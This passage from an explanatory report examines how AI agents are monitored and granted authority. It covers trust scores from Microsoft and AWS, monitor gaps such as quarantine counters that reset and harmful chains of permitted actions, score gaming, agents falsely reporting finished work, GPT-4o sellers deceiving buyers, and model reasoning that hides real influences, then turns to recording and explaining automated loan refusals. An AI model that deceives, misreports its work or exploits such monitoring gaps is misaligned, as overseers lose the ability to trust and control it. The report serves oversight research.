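A falling detection rate therefore has more than one possible cause. *Transparency Disclosures* treats the monitoring of written reasoning as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches harm. If several conditions seem to have failed, the earliest one indicates where the problem began. A company can partly separate the causes by running its monitor twice on the same planted cases, with and without the agent's reasoning. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 cases with the reasoning and 60 without it. If the figures for a new agent are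 70 and 60, the monitor still judges actions as well as before, but access to the reasoning now adds 10 cases instead of 30. A better monitor might recover some of the loss, but not information that the agent never wrote down.

Outsiders can't yet track these figures consistently across developers. *Transparency Disclosures* proposes that developers publish four indicators of how natural and faithful their models' written reasoning is and how effective monitoring is. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none publishes all four.

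## Trust scores that set how much an agent may do

OpenAI's monitor judges one run at a time. A company can also combine an agent's results over many runs into a trust score, and let that score decide what the agent may do next. In the online shop, the agent's score fell from 0.91 to 0.84 after the kettle refund, and it could then refund no more than $50 on its own. (A classifier's trust score, by contrast, rates a single prediction.)

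Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have each published a detailed design for a trust score that sets how much an agent may do. Neither publication reports a trial, so the designs aren't evidence that the scores prevent harm.

### Microsoft's score out of 1,000

In April 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, free software for controlling agents. It scores each agent's trustworthiness from 0 to 1,000. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) argues that a simple split between trusted and untrusted agents "doesn't capture reality". Microsoft's draft specification, *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), starts every new agent at 500. The score combines five ratings: policy compliance (25%), security (25%), output quality (20%), efficient use of resources (15%) and dealings with other agents (15%).

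Events such as a finished task or a broken rule produce signals between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). Each signal moves a rating a tenth of the way towards the signal's value. If the ratings use the same scale as the total,

new rating = 0.9 × old rating + 0.1 × (1,000 × signal).

Suppose an agent has 900 in all five ratings and then breaks a policy. Its compliance rating falls to 810. Compliance counts for a quarter of the total, so the total falls by 22.5 points to 877.5. By default, the penalty is the same however serious the breach. Each successful task counts as the best possible signal for both compliance and quality, and four successes bring the total back above 900.

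In another part of the toolkit, the penalty does depend on severity. The most serious kind of event subtracts 100 points, so an agent at 900 would still have 800, and lesser events subtract fewer. Agents that have dealt with the offender also lose part of that amount.

The total places the agent in one of five tiers: "verified partner" from 900, "trusted" from 700, "standard" from 500, "probationary" from 300 and "untrusted" below that. With the default settings, the toolkit generally permits actions at 500 or more, issues warnings below 400 and revokes the agent's credentials below 300. If it can't look up an agent's score, it uses 500, just enough for permission. This is odd because, under the same specification, failed trust checks should end in refusal.

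Scores also decay by two points for every hour without a good signal, down to a minimum of 100. An agent at 900 that is idle from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday loses 124 points and drops a tier.

### From behaviour counts to a lower score

The toolkit's behaviour monitor quarantines an agent after more than 100 tool calls in 60 seconds, 20 failed calls in a row, or 10 attempts to use a permission the agent lacks, according to Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025). Quarantine blocks the agent from interacting with the rest of the system for 15 minutes. When the quarantine ends, the monitor resets the counts of failures and denials to zero, so an agent could make 10 forbidden attempts, wait, and make 10 more.

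These counts affect the trust score only if a developer connects the two. In Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, one code sample records a policy violation whenever the monitor quarantines an agent. A longer sample blocks quarantined agents but doesn't lower their scores for being quarantined. In both samples, failed calls lower the score through the quality rating.

Twenty failures in a row would lower the quality rating of the agent at 900 to about 110, but its total only to about 740. A policy violation for the quarantine would bring the total to about 720, which is still "trusted". The failures may not be the agent's fault, since the tutorial's example is a timeout.

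Successes are a bigger problem, because the sample code counts a tool call that works as a successful task. The payment tool carried out the $400 kettle refund without an error, so the mistake would have raised the agent's score. Each of the 300 address lookups in an hour would have raised it too, and at five a minute they were far below the burst limit. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the toolkit's audit trail records what an agent attempted but not whether it achieved its purpose, and that the toolkit can't recognise a harmful sequence of individually permitted actions. The shop would have to supply better signals itself, such as complaints that its staff have confirmed.

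### How an agent earns and loses permissions at AWS

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a score from 0 to 100 based on an agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list |
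| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it has to keep its score above the next tier's entry level for a window of 50 actions. It loses that tier only if its score falls to five points below the entry level, so an agent near a boundary doesn't keep switching between tiers.

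The system demotes an agent immediately if its safety rating falls below a separate minimum or the software detects an injected instruction. When the safety rating falls below the minimum, the system also reinstalls the last version of the agent known to be stable. Without this minimum, good results elsewhere could offset a dangerously low safety rating in the weighted average. Human judgement also limits the safety rating: if operators reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, its rating can't exceed 70.

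A gateway outside the agent enforces the tier. It hides most forbidden tools and checks every call against written rules, so the agent can't raise its own tier.

The refund agent would begin by looking up orders. If it did this well, it could start issuing refunds, though a supervisor would still approve the risky ones. Each promotion relies on evidence from easier work than the work the agent will do next. Fifty correct lookups are weak evidence about whether the agent will confuse an item's price with the order total.

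### The arithmetic of a reputation

A simpler reputation score only counts successes and failures. Suppose an agent succeeds with an unknown probability p in every run, and that before the first run all values of p seem equally likely (a uniform prior). After s successes and f failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, and the average is

score = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

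This is the agent's success rate with one extra success and one extra failure added to its record. An agent with 98 successes and 2 failures scores 99/102, or about 0.971. One more failure lowers the score only to 99/103, or about 0.961, whether the agent refunded a dollar too much or emptied the shop's bank account.

A severity weight can fix this. If the shop counts the emptied account as 50 failures, the score falls to 99/152, or 0.651. But the score then no longer estimates how often the agent succeeds, and someone has to justify a weight of 50 rather than 500.

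Decay makes recent runs count for more. The shop could multiply both counts by 0.98 before adding each new run, which limits the combined weight of past runs to that of about 50 runs. If an agent fails ten times in a row after 1,000 clean runs, its score drops from 0.981 to 0.805 with decay, but only from 0.999 to 0.989 without it. Decay also reduces the effect of those failures quickly, and after another 100 clean runs the score is back at 0.957.

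The shop could also replace the average with a lower confidence bound, a value that p exceeds with 95% probability. This penalises a short record. An agent that succeeded in all 40 of its runs has a higher average than the agent with 98 successes in 100 (0.976 against 0.971), but its confidence bound is lower (0.930 against 0.939).

| Method | After 98 successes and 2 failures | After one more, disastrous failure |
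|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.971 | 0.961 |
| Disaster counted as 50 failures | 0.971 | 0.651 |
| Decay of 2% per run (first two runs failed) | 0.972 | 0.950 |
| Lower 95% bound | 0.939 | 0.926 |

Only the severity weight reflects how bad the failure was. The lower bound corrects for a lack of evidence, which is a different problem.

A spotless record can also be weak evidence. As with OpenAI's unflagged runs, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the sample size. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 100,000 bad runs in 10 million. After 50 perfect actions, the number in AWS's window, it could be nearly 6%.

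Microsoft also offers a version of its toolkit for the programming language TypeScript that uses Bayesian scoring, the family of methods to which the formula above belongs. Designs differ in how they treat an idle agent. If the shop also shrinks both counts with time, the score drifts towards 0.5, which means that the shop no longer knows much about the agent. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, propose

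T(t + Δt) = T(t) × e^(−λΔt),

where T is the trust score, Δt is the time without good evidence and λ sets the speed of decay. With λ at 0.01 per hour, the score halves in 69 hours and heads for zero, and their system tightens the agent's restrictions as it falls. This is safer if an attacker may have taken over the agent unnoticed, but it treats a lack of news as bad news.

### What the shop gains from a score

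Without a score, the shop might have to choose between an agent that can pay any refund and one that can only read orders. AWS says most teams make this kind of choice, and that read-only access wastes much of what an agent could do. A score allows steps in between, such as a $50 limit that rises to $200 after thousands of correct refunds. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly proposes that agents with a good enough reputation get standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and lose access when their trust metrics fall.

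A score also lets the shop restrict an agent before anyone has found the cause of a problem. How well this works depends on the rule for reducing the agent's authority. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) compared rules on 100 simulated records in which an agent's condition worsened for 20 steps and then recovered. One rule cut the agent's authority when a combined score fell by more than 0.1 in a single step, but restored it only after three good steps in a row. A symmetric rule also waited for three bad steps before cutting authority.

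When the agent got worse suddenly, the fast rule reacted at once and the symmetric rule two steps later. When Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, the fast rule almost never reacted, because hardly any single drop was large enough to trigger it. The agent then had more authority than its score justified for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. AWS's design should avoid this fault, since it also demotes an agent whose score gradually falls to the bottom of its tier. The simulation used only invented data, so it tests the rules' logic but not how well they would work in a real company.

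When there are many agents, a single scale helps staff decide which to examine first. It could also help companies deal with each other's agents. By default, Microsoft's software restricts communication with an outside agent that scores below 700, and it ignores any score the agent reports for itself. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a format for sending a trust score along with an agent's identity, but it is one contributor's draft, not an agreed standard. Even a shared format wouldn't make the scores comparable, because one agent may have earned its 850 by checking the weather and another by transferring money.

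### Weights that nobody has calibrated

Under AWS's weights, an agent that scores 70 for efficiency and 100 for everything else gets 95.5 overall, half a point too low for the autonomous tier. An agent that scores 85 for safety and 100 for everything else gets 97 and qualifies, unless the operator has set the safety floor above 85. The weights can therefore subject a less efficient agent to more supervision than a less safe one, which seems hard to justify.

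Thresholds can be just as arbitrary. An agent with 450 points is "probationary" in Microsoft's specification but "standard" in its tutorial, which starts that tier at 400. Shihab and colleagues say they chose their weights and thresholds as design values without calibrating them.

AWS offers the numbers as a starting template that users can change. That is useful for an organization that knows how much harm its mistakes do. But to choose weights that predict harm, the organization would need records of past harm, and a new agent has hardly any.

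### Easy tasks and new models

An agent that has paid 5,000 small refunds correctly may never have handled a partial return from a large order. Its trust score would be close to 1, but the shop could infer almost nothing from it about how well the agent would handle such a return. *AgentReputation* (2026) makes the same point about software work, where skill at debugging shouldn't count as evidence that an agent can audit security.

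*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns trust to each skill rather than to the agent as a whole. For each skill, the agent works at one of four levels: it drafts actions that nobody carries out, acts after a person approves, acts while a person checks a sample, or acts freely and is audited later. A sales agent could assess potential customers by itself but only draft contract terms. Legal commitments and refunds above a threshold need approval regardless of the agent's record elsewhere. The design doesn't specify how results should move a skill from one level to the next, which is what a trust score is meant to determine.

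Separate scores also leave less evidence for each skill. If an agent's 300 clean runs cover ten skills equally, each skill has 30, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. The shop would have to decide which tasks are similar enough to share a record.

An agent's track record can also become misleading when the agent changes. Microsoft's identity record requires a name, a cryptographic key and a responsible person's email address, but has no field for the model version. If the shop replaces the model and keeps the identity, the new model inherits the old one's score. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists many other such changes, including new prompts, tools, memories and learned skills, and argues that an agent's authority should depend on current evidence.

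Microsoft's toolkit has a partial safeguard. It compares the agent's actions in the last hour with those of the last 30 days and raises an alert if the mix has changed a lot. A new model that makes the same calls but misreads the results would not trigger the alert.

AWS tests every change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions before release, and blocks the release if the agent makes even one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test. This protects the shop better than a score alone, but it may miss updates the supplier makes to the model without telling the shop. The shop could also discount the agent's record after each update. If the record held 980 successes and 20 failures and the shop kept a tenth of each, the lower confidence bound would fall from 0.971 to 0.939 until the new version had built up its own record.

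### When the score becomes the target

Even if an agent doesn't know its score, a developer who is tired of approval requests can adjust the agent until the score rises. Under Microsoft's sample code, one easy way would be to split each lookup into ten smaller ones, because every successful call sends good signals.

Online marketplaces have long had this problem with human sellers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on fake reviews, manipulated scores and sellers who exploit a good reputation just before they leave. On eBay, negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left. A seller with no future customers has little use for a good score, so the threat of losing it no longer deters misconduct.

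Lei and colleagues then let OpenAI's GPT-4o play both buyers and sellers in a simulated market. The sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's ratings. With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented what they sold. The deception decreased when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged it. A seller's profit was

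profit = price − production cost − forfeited deposit.

Suppose a good product costs $6 to make, a poor one costs $2, and anything advertised as good sells for $10. An honest seller earns $4 per sale and a cheat earns $8, but the cheat loses $1 if they forfeit a $9 deposit. The deposit deters cheating even on a seller's last day, when a bad rating no longer would, provided that the buyer challenges the sale.

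It is less clear how much such penalties would influence an AI agent. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that reputation theory assumes sellers who respond rationally to incentives, whereas a language model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt. A marketplace also can't see the truth, only complaints, which are noisy and biased. The shop should therefore treat demotion mainly as a way to limit damage. It could aim any deterrent at the company that supplies the agent, perhaps by requiring a deposit like the security bonds Huang and colleagues suggest.

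The designers have some defences against gaming. AWS adds invented cases, for which the correct behaviour is known, to a small share of live traffic and checks which tools the agent calls. This should expose an agent that does well only on easy work, as long as the cases are hard enough and the agent can't tell them from real ones. *The Agentic Company OS* forbids agents from editing their own trust levels.

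### AgentAudit's scores for completed runs

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses trust scores to find where an agent went wrong. The program reads the trace after a run ends and doesn't change the agent's permissions. It compares the run with the correct answers and expected tool calls for a test task, and gives ten scores from 0 to 100. The scores for whether the user's instruction stayed intact and whether the tools returned correct results count for 15% each, while security counts for only 8%.

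With those weights, an agent with 0 for security and 100 for everything else would score 92. Nag and colleagues therefore cap the total at 30 if security, execution integrity or the faithful use of tool results scores below 30. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a testing program, AgentTrust (unrelated to Yang's), with a stricter rule that sets an agent's whole score to zero if it uses a single tool it hasn't declared. Red Hat excludes errors caused by a broken tool from the score, whereas Microsoft's sample code would count them against the agent.

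AgentAudit reports a confidence figure next to each of its ten scores, based on how well fixed checks, comparisons of meaning and AI judges agree. It doesn't merge these figures into one. A reader can therefore tell a low score that all the methods support from one that they dispute, which isn't possible with Microsoft's total or AWS's. But the figure measures confidence in the assessment of a finished run, and the next run may fail even if all the methods agree that this one went well.

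Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score, 95.1, followed by GPT-5 with 80.6. GPT-5 scored 30 on two tasks, one with a malicious email and one with an attempt to bypass its safety rules. The cap keeps a severe failure visible in the score for a single task, but averaging across tasks obscures it.

The ranking is weak evidence. Each model did each task only once, the weights still need calibration, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which also ranked first. Some labels also conflict with the scores. AgentAudit classified both leading models as complying with a malicious instruction in a trip-planning task that contained no attack, yet scored them 90 and 91 on that task.

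A single test run can be misleading. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations on 108 tasks. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of tasks received scores in more than one band over five runs. All the models also had runs that passed without any traceable work behind the answer, and runs in which the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

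### Whether scores predict failures

No study appears to have tested whether an agent's trust score predicts its later failures. The simulation by Shihab and colleagues comes closest, but it takes the agent's trust as given and tests only how quickly permissions should follow. Without such a study, a company can't know whether agents that score 900 fail less often than agents that score 700, or by how much.

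Comparing failure rates in ordinary use could easily give the wrong answer, because the score changes the conditions the agent works under. Suppose high-scoring agents get 1% of refunds wrong and low-scoring agents 3%, but supervisors check the low-scoring agents' refunds and catch 80% of the mistakes. The low-scoring agents would then have a failure rate of only 0.6% and look safer than the high-scoring ones. The hospital had a similar problem when doctors prevented the illnesses that its model had predicted.

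A fair test would give agents with different scores the same tasks and permissions, then count their mistakes. The shop could do this without risking money, since Microsoft's toolkit has a "shadow mode" that logs the actions an agent proposes without carrying them out. The shop could run all its agents on the same 10,000 past returns, including awkward ones like the kettle, and check whether agents with higher scores proposed fewer wrong refunds. Until it has the results, it would be sensible to remove permissions when an agent's score is low, but still require the supervisor's approval for refunds above $200, however high the score.

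## The record of one decision: a refused loan

Trust scores summarize many runs, so they do little to explain why a company turned one person down. Suppose a woman applies online for a $12,000 car loan on March 3, 2026, and the lender's software rejects her application within a second. She asks why. One of the lender's employees reviews her complaint in June, and she takes the lender to court in 2029.

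The software starts at 460 points, adds points for five factors and approves anyone who reaches 620.

| Factor | Her details | Her points | Average points of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 46% | 20 | 45 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 2 | 25 | 40 |
| Time at current address | 8 months | 20 | 30 |
| Age of the car | 9 years | 15 | 20 |
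| Time in current job | 11 years | 60 | 30 |

Her factors add up to 140 points, which gives her a score of 600.

### What the lender has to store

The lender must store the input values as they stood on March 3, because they can change later. Suppose the woman disputes one of the missed payments and the credit bureau deletes it on March 20. If the lender kept only a link to her current credit file, the reviewer in June would find one missed payment, worth 50 points instead of 25, and calculate a score of 625. The software would appear to have refused someone who passed. The lender must also store the source of each value, so that the reviewer can tell a mistake by the bureau from one on the application form.

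The record needs the score, the pass mark, and the versions of the scoring model and lending policy, because the model and the policy can change on different days. If the lender raised the pass mark from 600 to 620 on March 1, the woman would have got the loan in February with the same score.

The lender should also store the reasons it gave her, any action by an employee, the time, and the final outcome. That outcome may differ from the initial refusal, since a loan officer might have offered her $8,000 the next day.

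### The Decision Event Schema

Solozobov's proposed format for such records, the Decision Event Schema, sorts the fields into six groups.

| Field group | What it could hold for this loan |
|---|---|
| Decision context | Her five inputs, each with its source and version, and the software settings in force |
| Decision logic | The scoring model, the score of 600, the policy version and the output "refuse" |
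| Decision boundary | An earlier fraud check that cleared her, and what the software does if that check is unavailable |
| Quality indicators | How many inputs were present, how old they were, and the decision's risk level |
| Human override record | Whether a person changed the result, who did so, why, and how long they took |
| Temporal metadata | The time, a sequence number, the retention period and a hash chain, which makes later changes detectable |

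The logs most firms already have would each cover part of this. Machine-learning tools such as MLflow log details of the model's run but not the lending policy or the loan officer's action. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing requests through software, would show that the credit bureau took 340 milliseconds to reply and that the scoring service ran next. It has no standard place for the reasons for a decision, though engineers can add their own fields.

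Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against written rules, comes closest to recording the full decision. Its decision log would show the input score of 600, which policy applied and the refusal. But it wouldn't show how the score was calculated, where the underlying data came from or whether an employee intervened.

Solozobov's format requires only ten fields in every record: the schema version, the decision's identifier and type, the type of logic, the output, whether an override occurred, the time, the sequence number, the hash chain and the level of detail. A valid record could therefore show that the software refused a loan at 10:42 and that nobody overrode it, but omit the inputs and score behind the refusal. The published outline also has no separate field for the pass mark or the reasons given to the applicant, so a lender would have to add both.

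The format requires a record of human review only when an employee overrides the software. That record must include an identifier for the employee (by default a pseudonym), a rationale, and both the original and the new result. An employee who reads the file and agrees with the refusal may leave no trace of the review. The lender might later need to prove that a person took part, because some EU rights depend on whether the decision was fully automated. Solozobov acknowledges that his format records the fact of oversight but not its quality, though a very short time to override may suggest that someone was approving cases without reading them.

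By default, the format replaces personal data with hashes, short codes calculated from the data. The reviewer can use a hash to check that a figure of 46% is the one the software used, but can't recover the figure from it. For inputs that an auditor will have to read, Solozobov recommends encryption instead, with the keys kept safe. The lender can later erase the data by destroying the key. A US lender should probably take this advice, since Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit decisions, requires it to keep the information itself.

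### Storing less for routine decisions

Full records take up space and time, so Solozobov proposes three tiers. Every decision gets at least a light record of 200 to 500 bytes, which holds little beyond the compulsory fields. Decisions that cross a set threshold, such as a minimum confidence level, get a record of 2 to 5 kilobytes that includes the inputs and a shortened account of the logic. High-stakes or unusual decisions get a full record of 5 to 20 kilobytes.

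He evaluated the format on paper. He compared it with existing formats, then used published speeds for five kinds of tamper-evident logging to estimate how much his larger records would slow them down. He expects light records to cut throughput by a factor of 2 to 5 and full records by a factor of 10 to 50.

| Mechanism | Published speed, records per second | Estimate for light records | Estimate for full records |
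|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, one worker | about 130 | 25–65 | 3–13 |
| Merkle tree (a branching structure of hashes) | about 12,000 | 3,000–6,000 | 300–1,000 |
| Protected hardware | over 1 million | 200,000–500,000 | 20,000–100,000 |

The published speeds come from other systems with other kinds of records, and nobody had timed this format. Solozobov notes that the hash-chain estimates are probably too low, because the benchmark behind them already used structured records.

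Even the lowest estimate would be ample for most lenders. A lender with 10,000 applications a day handles about one every nine seconds. At 20 kilobytes each, full records for 25 months would take about 150 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The tiers make sense for a payment network that screens thousands of transactions a second, but for loans they would save very little money, and the lender would have to choose a tier before it knew which refusals people would challenge. Solozobov recommends at least the middle tier for every decision by a system that EU law classes as high-risk, a class that includes most software that scores people's creditworthiness.

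### What a US lender has to tell the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. Telling the woman only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards doesn't satisfy that regulation.

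The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* says that a lender's reasons for refusing a loan must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one. The lender must name "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how the car's age relates to repayment. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

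The lender can use any of several methods to pick the reasons. One method compares the applicant's points with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The woman's largest gap is 25 points for debt payments, followed by 15 for missed payments. Another method uses the average for all applicants. If those averages were 40 points for debt payments and 60 for missed payments, her gaps would be 20 and 35, and missed payments would come first. Both lists would comply, so a reviewer who doesn't know which method and averages the lender used could easily mistake a correct list for an error.

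The record also has to show at which stage the lender refused her. If she failed the automatic score, the reasons for the refusal must come from the score. If she passed it and a loan officer then refused her, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score fell in a middle band that requires an officer's judgement, they must come from both.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender to keep its records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. These are the application, any other recorded information the lender used to evaluate it, the notice and the statement of reasons. For business credit the period is generally 12 months, and for larger businesses it can be as short as 60 days. A lender that enters parts of a paper form into a computer and bases its decision only on those parts may keep just what it entered.

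The rule doesn't mention model versions or pass marks, so a lender could keep every listed document and still be unable to recalculate the score. The retention period is also shorter than the five years that applicants have to sue. The lender could delete the woman's records in April 2028, a year before her case begins. It must keep them longer only if it learns of an investigation, an enforcement proceeding or a lawsuit before the retention period ends.

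### Which federal guidance still stands

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders may not use a model too complex for them to understand if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing a loan. It also warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

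The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) described the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The circular stated the rule clearly, but it only interpreted the law. The duty to give accurate reasons still applies to lenders with opaque models, because it is in Regulation B and in the official commentary, which the CFPB last amended in July 2026.

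The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) deals with lenders who tick reasons on the bureau's sample form. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn in its online library but has no such note on this one. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports a new Circular 2026-03, dated May 5, 2026, that again holds lenders responsible for accurate reasons when they use complex algorithms. That description closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular, so the magazine may have confused the two. A lender should look for the original circular before relying on the report.

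### What an EU lender has to explain

The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

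A Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give CK. The expert's list included the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answers.

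In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, even if the system is complex. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the headline of the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

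The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The car lender could tell the woman that if she had missed one payment instead of two, she would have scored 625 and got the loan. To work this out, the lender would need her original inputs and the March version of the model.

The agency had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that argues this must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't set a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure. A lender therefore needs a short explanation for the applicant and a full record for the authority. The two must also match, since the Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it had sent to CK and the profile behind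 the refusal.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives the person a right to an explanation from the deployer, here the lender. The right covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. It applies when a decision relies on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

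The GDPR right that CK relied on applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 has no such condition, so it can also help an applicant when a loan officer made the decision after looking at a score. To answer that applicant, the lender would need to know what the officer saw and how much the score influenced the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The EU is phasing in the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

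### Rerunning a decision and explaining it

Replaying a decision means running the stored inputs through the same model and rules and checking that the result is the same, while explaining it means identifying what determined that result. A lender may be able to do only one of these.

The car lender's scoring model is easy to replay. Anyone with the March inputs and points table can add 460, 20, 25, 20, 15 and 60 and get 600. A more complicated model can also be rerun exactly if its file never changes and the lender has kept the software that prepares the data. But an exact rerun of a large neural network shows only that it produces the same number again. Solozobov accepts this limit. For such models, his format records the inputs, the output and the authority under which the model ran, and the lender needs a separate method to explain the result.

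Hosted language models are much harder to replay. Suppose the lender uses one, through another company's online service, to read applicants' bank statements and add up their debt payments. In March its total was $1,840 a month, or 46% of the woman's $4,000 income. When the reviewer submits the same statements in June, the total is $1,400, or 35%. With that figure, she would have received 45 points instead of 20 and passed.

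Since March, the provider may have updated the model under the same name, or withdrawn the old version and forced the lender to switch. Most language models also choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, the result can vary, because computers round as they add and the order of addition affects the total. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks and everything it writes afterwards.

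The June result therefore can't establish what happened in March or which figure is right. Someone has to read the bank statements to find the right figure. The lender should have stored the statements, its instructions to the model, the settings, the most exact version name available and the model's complete answer. It could then replay every later step from the stored figure of $1,840, even if it could never reproduce that figure.

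### Reasons that a language model writes

A lender could also let a language model make the whole decision and write down its reasoning, for example, "Her income is irregular, so repayment is uncertain." That looks like the statement of reasons that Regulation B requires, so the lender may be tempted to copy it into the notice.

But the model's written reasoning is also an output, and it may leave out what influenced the result. The lender could test this by submitting the woman's application 200 times, 100 with her real address and 100 with one in a richer neighbourhood. If the model refused 70 of the first group and 40 of the second, and cited irregular income every time, her address evidently affected some of the decisions even though it never appeared in the reasoning. A notice that gave only her income as the reason would then probably be inaccurate.

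The written reasoning still belongs in the file. If it mentions debt payments of $1,840 but the bank statements add up to $1,400, the reviewer can find a likely error within minutes. OpenAI's monitor also uses agents' reasoning as a lead for people to investigate. Some designers leave reasoning out of the official record. Solozobov describes Faramesh, a control system for agents that excludes reasoning to keep its records consistent. Its developer accepts that Faramesh can't establish what an agent intended.

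### Complete records of unlawful decisions

A complete, genuine and easily replayed record can still describe an illegal decision. Under the official commentary, a sound scoring system may consider age but may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Suppose the lender's table took 30 points from everyone over 65. The log of a 70-year-old's refusal would pass every integrity check. It would show the model version, the correct total and the deduction, which would be strong evidence against the lender.

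Other violations appear only when someone compares many records. Suppose loan officers may approve applicants who narrowly miss the pass mark of 620, and they do so for 30 of 100 white applicants and 12 of 100 Black applicants with similar finances. If the officers treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 such comparisons. But no single file contains any sign of it, since each approval has a name and a sensible rationale, and each refusal correctly states that the score was below 620.

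US regulators recently narrowed the legal use of such comparisons. For nearly 50 years, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender applied the same rule to everyone. A CFPB rule issued in April 2026 removed the test, effective July 21. NCLC objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) that the change goes against decades of consistent authority. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

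At least two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance opened the earlier one with its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). On October 29, Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced another, brought by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

The loan officers' approvals would matter even if the rule survives. Treating similar applicants differently because of race is still illegal, even if no one intended it, and the commentary gives relaxed standards for some applicants as an example. But the lender may be unable to check whether its approvals differed by race. Regulation B requires lenders to request an applicant's race and sex for a mortgage on the applicant's main home, but generally forbids them to ask for car loans. A car lender's decision logs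 could therefore lack the data needed to reveal the pattern, even if they are otherwise complete.

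## What an outside auditor needs from an agent's records

An auditor investigating an AI agent may have to start without knowing which program acted or which policy it applied, whereas the car lender at least knows both for the refused loan.

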